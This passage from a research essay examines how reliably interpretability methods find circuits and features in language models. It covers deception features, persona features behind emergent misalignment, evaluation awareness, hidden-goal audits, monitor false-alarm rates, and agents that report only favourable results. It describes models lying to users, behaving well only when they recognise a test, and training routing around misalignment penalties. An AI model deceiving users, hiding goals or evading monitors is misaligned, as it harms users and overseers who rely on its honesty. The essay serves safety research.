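| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Circuits from the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands, and the extra edges helped everywhere. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. In a smaller experiment on the verb task, circuits with different edges also worked across bands.

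To check that their test could detect more than one mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to use two. The first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

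Mahale rejects the one-mechanism explanation for the names task. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, but about 59.7% would be expected by chance given their accuracies, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015. But two incomplete copies of one mechanism could also fail on unrelated prompts. In the copying experiment, pairs of circuits from the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. With accuracies of 88% to 96%, they would agree on about 79% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated. Agreement on individual prompts therefore doesn't show whether the circuits share one mechanism in either study.

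The experiments with added edges are better evidence, and so is a test that swaps activations between prompts, which doesn't depend on the circuits. In the four larger models, swapping between prompts from different bands made the model give the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as swapping within a band.

The conclusion is well supported for word frequency, and there is no obvious reason why frequency would change how a model copies. It may not extend to Wu and colleagues' sentence templates or to Mahale's settings, many of which produced circuits that barely worked. Circuits with different edges may therefore still use the same mechanism, and researchers who suspect a difference should test each circuit on the other circuit's prompts.

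Whether the instability matters also depends on how the circuits are used. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searched for circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B using two samples of examples. For sycophancy, the two circuits' edges had a Jaccard index of 0.58, but the steering directions built from them had a cosine similarity of 0.97, because each direction averages over many features. The circuits could therefore be acceptable for steering the model, but not for identifying the edges responsible for sycophancy.

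A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether it is tested as a set of edges or a set of components. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every selected component, including edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points for the edges shared by all five conditions. They recommend testing only the selected edges, repeating the search at least three times, and keeping the edges that most searches find.

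### A guarantee against changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn repeated searches into a formal guarantee. Their method works with any discovery algorithm.

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, and run the algorithm on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
3. Include a component if it appears in nearly every run, exclude it if it appears in almost none, and otherwise abstain.

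A Bonferroni correction over all components keeps the chance of any wrong certificate from these random runs at or below 0.1%.

In the main image experiments, the deletion probability was 0.6, and a component had to appear in at least 95% of runs. Replacing one image can affect only the 40% of runs that keep it, so a component's rate of inclusion can fall from 95% to 55% at worst, which is still a majority. Two replacements could affect 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of runs and overturn the majority, so the guarantee covers only one change. With higher deletion probabilities on language tasks, it covered between 8 and 59 changes.

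Anani and colleagues prove something weaker than the guarantee they describe, which is that the circuit stays the same. A component at 55% still has a majority but no longer meets the 95% requirement, so the method could abstain on that component when run on the edited dataset.

The main drawback is that the method abstains on many components. With 50 images per concept, it abstained on 50% to 75% of them when it had to guarantee stability against many changes. With 500 images, it abstained on less than 30% for up to 11 changes. The components it drops may often be unnecessary. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the best certified circuit kept 12.9% of the edges and the best EAP-IG circuit kept 30%, and both answered every test prompt correctly.

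Large guarantees can also be based on very little data per run. For the years task, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts and deleted each with probability 0.99. That leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37% of runs, so the certificate would depend partly on what the algorithm returns with no data. A component that the model needs on only 5% of prompts would rarely appear in circuits found from such small samples, and the method could certify that it does not belong in the circuit.

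The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not to the metric, the ablation or the corruption. In Mahale's experiment, the seed that selected the prompts mattered less than any other choice.

### Stable results can still be wrong

An algorithm that returned the same 100 edges for every dataset would be perfectly stable but useless. A biased algorithm can similarly repeat the same error across datasets. For example, attribution patching badly underestimates the importance of head L4H11 in GPT-2 small. If the error is similar on new prompts, searches will keep leaving the head out, and a method that certifies stability could certify circuits that wrongly exclude it.

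A finding still needs to be stable, but only in the respects the researcher claims. Researchers who claim that 50 particular edges carry out a behaviour need to find those same edges again with new prompts or settings. If they claim only that the model copies a word by finding its earlier occurrence, the computation has to reappear, but it can use different edges.

Replication in a second cohort has the same limits in genomics. Testing new patients exposes findings that arose by chance in the first group. But if both studies leave out the same confounder, such as the mix of cell types in the blood, both can identify the same false mediator. Reanalysing one cohort with several methods, as in the Taiwan Biobank study, shows how much the results depend on the method, but all the results are still affected by whatever is unusual about those patients.

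Researchers can easily test a circuit on new prompts, much as they would replicate a finding in a second cohort, or reanalyze the original prompts with different settings. They can also replace attribution patching with exact patching. But even exact patching depends on the choice of ablation, so planting a known circuit in advance tests more directly whether a stable result is correct.

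## What do these errors mean for claims about deception, refusal or hidden goals?

The task with Mary and John has a clear right answer and almost unlimited examples. Researchers looking for deception or a hidden goal usually have few examples, many of them artificial, and may not know what behaviour to look for. The best-known searches have relied on a ranking, interventions and human judgement, without stating an error rate for the final list.

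### Deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In the largest, about 65% of the features never activated in a 10-million-token sample, which left about 11.7 million candidates. Templeton and colleagues called the silent features dead, but some may only be rare. A feature that activates on one token in 100 million has a 90% chance of staying silent in a sample of that size.

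The researchers mostly searched by writing prompts about a concept and looking at which features were active. They often dropped features that were also active on contrasting prompts, and they used automatically generated labels to sort the rest. They found features for secrecy, manipulation and treacherous turns, among others. They then fixed selected features at several times their highest observed activation and read the output. When they set the secrecy feature to five times its maximum, the model's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user.

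In one case study, a model was asked to forget a word and claimed that it had, although it cannot do this. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When researchers raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and admitted that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. Both features can therefore change the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the false claim normally depended on either of them. Since two features with different labels had much the same effect on this one prompt, it would help to know how many unrelated features would also produce it.

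Templeton and colleagues also ranked some features by attribution, which identified the features with the largest ablation effects better than activity did in one example. The model had to name the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

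*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the text that activates them most strongly. It claims that most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The same could be true of a "deception" feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also warns against reading much into the existence of such features, because a model can represent lies without lying.

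### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the features responsible in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their search resembles a mediation study with the bad training data as the exposure.

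1. Measure how much each of 2.1 million features rises after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers. This corresponds to α_j.
2. Take the 1,000 features that rose most, and steer the original model with each one at a fixed strength. This corresponds to β_j.
3. For the features that produced the most misalignment, adjust the strength so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent. Keep the ten strongest.
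4. Steer the misaligned models away from each of the ten, and check that misalignment falls.

The strongest feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

| | Templeton and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Up to 33.6 million | 2.1 million |
| Ranking rule | Activity on chosen prompts, or attribution | Rise in activation after fine-tuning |
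| Tested by intervention | Selected examples | 1,000 |
| Controls | Contrasting prompts; linear probes in a few cases | Models trained on correct answers; steering in both directions |
| Error rate for the list | None in the main text | None in the main text |

The 990 features that Wang and colleagues rejected also serve as rough controls. Steering with them at the same strength produced less misalignment, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the effects of the final ten. But the researchers selected and tested features on the same 44 prompts, so the measured effects of the ten are probably somewhat too large. Steering may also add more of a feature than fine-tuning does. A closer test of mediation would return each feature in the misaligned model to its value before fine-tuning.

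Wang and colleagues number each feature by its rank in step 1, so we can see how well that ranking worked. The final ten had ranks 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. The nine features that rose most were all eliminated, and a shortlist of the top 200 would have missed six of the final ten.

A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), relied more on labels. The researchers classified by hand the 200 features with the highest and lowest changes after fine-tuning. Most had no apparent connection with alignment and responded to things like particular tokens or prompt structure. The researchers then chose about 30 features per model for steering. In every model, fine-tuning had strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), and weakened features for refusal.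 Wang and colleagues also found sarcasm features, which is encouraging.

However, choosing features by label before testing them can exclude real mediators. Wang and colleagues interpreted their features only after steering with them, and two of their ten turned out to represent miscellaneous fiction and first-person narrative. Someone choosing by label might well have rejected both.

### Looking for a problem nobody has described

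Wang and colleagues consider their case a relatively easy audit because they already knew which behaviour to look for, an automatic grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow enough for misalignment to stand out among its effects. They contrast this with the broader problem of finding unknown behaviour, citing Anthropic's 2025 audit of a model with a planted hidden objective.

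Because researchers planted the objective, they can check whether the auditors' conclusion is right. But a correct conclusion is weak evidence about the individual features the auditors used, because one informative feature or a few revealing answers could be enough to guess the objective.

Wang and colleagues tried part of the harder problem by ranking features on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but testing them by steering required prompts that elicit the known misbehaviour.

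A model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested would look safer than it is. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness as its motivating example. If such steering uses the wrong feature, or misses a second feature that does the same job, the model may still recognise the test and behave well. The researchers could then wrongly conclude that its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the test. If the steering damages the model in general, its behaviour may get worse for that reason, and they could wrongly conclude that its good behaviour does depend on recognising the test. They therefore need to compare the results with those of equally strong steering along unrelated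 features.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic tool that doesn't start from a list of features. One copy of a model turns an activation into a text description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model was aware of being evaluated when its written output did not mention it. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. Such checks are essential because a correction for multiple tests requires a number of tests, and the number of possible descriptions is unlimited.

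According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully through their components. Over the past year, it has shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's output may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

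Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate particular incidents, such as cyberattacks by models on real systems. The estimand then becomes a feature's effect in a single transcript. If investigators have the full transcript, they can replay it with the feature patched and measure the effect on the model's next-token probabilities without sampling error. They would still need other cases to show that the same mechanism operates elsewhere.

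### A mechanism active once in 10,000 prompts

Suppose a deception mechanism activates on one in 10,000 ordinary prompts and always makes the model give a false answer that it would not otherwise give. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none that activate it, and about 30,000 prompts are needed for a 95% chance of at least one. The mechanism raises the rate of false answers on ordinary prompts by only 0.01 percentage points, so a search with any reasonable minimum average effect would reject it.

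Researchers therefore have to write prompts that provoke the behaviour, which makes the results harder to apply to ordinary use. Suppose they find a feature that activates on 90% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones. The table shows how a monitor based on this feature would perform in a balanced test and in a million ordinary conversations.

| | Balanced test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies | 1,000 | 100 |
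| Honest replies | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 98.9% | 0.9% |

The feature would have to activate on no more than about 0.009% of honest replies for at least half of its alarms in ordinary use to be correct. Estimating a rate that low takes tens of thousands of honest conversations, but these are easy to collect.

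The 90% detection rate is harder to check. If the test prompts tell the model to play a dishonest character, the search may find a feature for role-play instead of one for deception. That feature could pass a test on new prompts of the same kind and still fail to activate when the model deceives a real user.

### When missing a mechanism costs more

A search that reports nothing has a false discovery rate of zero, even if it missed a hidden goal. Support for the claim that a model has no hidden goal therefore depends on the search's power, which is its chance of detecting a goal that exists. Suppose that before the search there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If the search would detect such a goal 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to 1.1%. If it would detect one only 20% of the time, the chance is still 8.2%.

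The relative costs of the two errors also affect which candidates deserve a closer look. Suppose that following up a false candidate costs one unit of effort and missing a real mechanism costs 1,000. If the follow-up would settle the matter, it is worthwhile for any candidate with more than about a 0.1% chance of being real:

chance of being real × 1,000 > chance of being false × 1

A list with an FDR of 0.1 is much stricter, since about 90% of its candidates should be real on average. A safety team could keep a long list of candidates to investigate and a short, error-controlled list of mechanisms it claims to have found.

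An intervention can also fail because the search missed part of the mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses two earlier attempts to prevent misalignment during training. One penalised known misalignment features, but training had bypassed the penalty by the second pass through the data. The other penalised the direction of an unwanted trait, and the model came to represent the trait along other directions. The 2026 paper instead removed a whole set of directions, which prevented misalignment from returning in the second pass. A short list of features may therefore not be enough to remove a behaviour, even if the list is accurate.

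False findings can also do harm when developers act on them. A developer who suppresses a feature that has nothing to do with deception may believe the problem is solved. Steering even a correctly identified feature can have unwanted effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it more resistant to jailbreaks but worsened its performance on general benchmarks.

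### Searches run by AI agents

AI agents can now carry out such investigations themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their text descriptions of activations and asked them to carry out a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model. The agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed without access to the model's training data.

An agent can test far more hypotheses than a person and may report only the one that worked. Suppose an agent runs independent tests on 200 features that do nothing. The chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.001 or less is 18%. If 20 agents each test a different 200, the chance is 98%. A reader who sees only the best result can't correct for multiple testing without knowing how many tests the agents ran.

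Agents can also vary the prompts, metric and ablation until a result looks good. Mahale had 15,840 combinations of settings for the names task in GPT-2 small alone. A record of the features tested would therefore be incomplete without the settings, including those of abandoned runs. The software that runs the interventions could log all of this automatically, which is safer than relying on the agent's account.

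Another safeguard is to keep a set of prompts hidden from the agent. The agent can explore on other prompts and then submit, for example, ten findings with fixed settings. A separate program tests these findings on the hidden prompts, and the correction needs to cover only those ten tests, however many the agent tried before. If the agent sees the results, revises its findings and resubmits them, correcting for ten tests is no longer enough. The researcher then has to either use new prompts or count every submission and allow for what the earlier results revealed.

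The hidden prompts protect only against chance. A feature for role-play would still pass if they involve role-play too.

### A worked search through one million features

Suppose researchers want to know which of a million features lead a model to deny something it has done. Both prompts in each pair show the same log, in which the model deleted a file, and ask whether it deleted anything. Only one prompt gives the model a reason to hide the deletion. The researchers measure the probability that the model answers "No" when the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No".

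1. **Fix the claim.** Write down the population of prompt pairs, the outcome, an FDR target of q = 0.1 and a minimum effect of 2 percentage points. The intervention is to ablate a feature by giving it its value from the version without a reason to hide the deletion.
2. **Screen.** Run attribution patching on 2,000 pairs, and keep the 200 features whose ablation is expected to lower the probability of a false "No" the most.
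3. **Form groups.** Put features with similar directions or similar activating text together, using only the screening data. Suppose this gives 60 groups.
4. **Ablate exactly.** Draw 1,000 fresh pairs at random from the population, and ablate each of the 200 features on every pair.
5. **Test the features.** Start each feature's e-value at 1, multiply it after every pair by 1 + 0.5 × (drop in probability − 0.02), and apply e-BH across the 200.
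6. **Test the groups.** Ablate each group as a whole on the same pairs, calculate its e-value in the same way, and apply e-BH across the 60.
7. **Run matched controls.** For each reported feature, ablate three others that are about as active and as strong but were not on the shortlist.

The multiplier in step 5 averages at most 1 if the true average drop is 2 points or less, so the result is a valid e-value for the minimum effect. Each feature needs an e-value of at least 200 / (0.1 × 10) = 200 if there are ten findings, or 2,000 if there is only one.

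Suppose the drop varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points. After 1,000 pairs, a feature with an average drop of 5 points would typically reach an e-value of about 860,000. A feature with an average drop of 3 points would typically reach only about 42 and stay off the list, and it would typically need roughly 1,400 pairs to pass 200. The researchers should therefore say they searched for effects of about 5 points, even though the formal minimum is 2.

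The groups need their own test because the FDR for features doesn't carry over to groups. Suppose a search returns ten features. Nine belong to one group that matters, and the tenth is a false finding in its own group. The false discovery rate is then 10% for features but 50% for groups. Testing whole groups also helps with feature splitting, because a group can pass even if each of its features falls below the minimum effect. A pass supports the claim that the group has an effect, but not that every feature in it does.

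The search needs matched controls because the e-values can't show whether a reported feature's effect is specific to that feature. The researchers should also check that ablating the group doesn't change answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions.

With ten reported features, the search takes the equivalent of 300,000 forward passes, compared with a billion for exact ablation of every feature on 1,000 pairs:

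| Step | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching on 2,000 pairs | 8,000 |
| Unmodified model on both prompts of 1,000 pairs | 2,000 |
| 200 features on 1,000 pairs | 200,000 |
| 60 groups on 1,000 pairs | 60,000 |
| 30 controls on 1,000 pairs | 30,000 |

### Errors that remain

The most serious gap is the 999,800 features the researchers never ablate individually. Attribution patching may underestimate the effect of an important one, and a shortlist of 200 may be too short, as it would have been for the ranking Wang and colleagues used. Patching random subsets of the discarded features can put an upper limit on the size of a missed individual effect, but it can still miss redundant features. The search also can't find a mechanism that the dictionary doesn't represent. Grouping features by direction or activating text can miss those that have absorbed part of a concept, because they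 can differ from the main feature in both.

The researchers could estimate how often the search misses a mechanism by training copies of the model to deny other actions through planted mechanisms, then running all seven steps on each copy. The estimate would apply to natural mechanisms only to the extent that they resemble the planted ones.

Even with e-BH, more than 10% of this particular list could be false. All the prompts also come from one artificial scenario, so drawing fresh pairs from it doesn't show what the model would do after deleting a real file, or whether it would mislead the user in a longer reply that avoids a plain "No".

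Even if every reported group were correct, the researchers would know only which features contribute to false denials in this scenario, with this dictionary and this version of the model. They would not know whether the model denies the deletion to pursue a goal or because the prompt resembles stories in which people hide their mistakes. To find out, they would have to test whether the same features also affect other behaviour that serves the supposed goal, in situations that don't resemble such stories.
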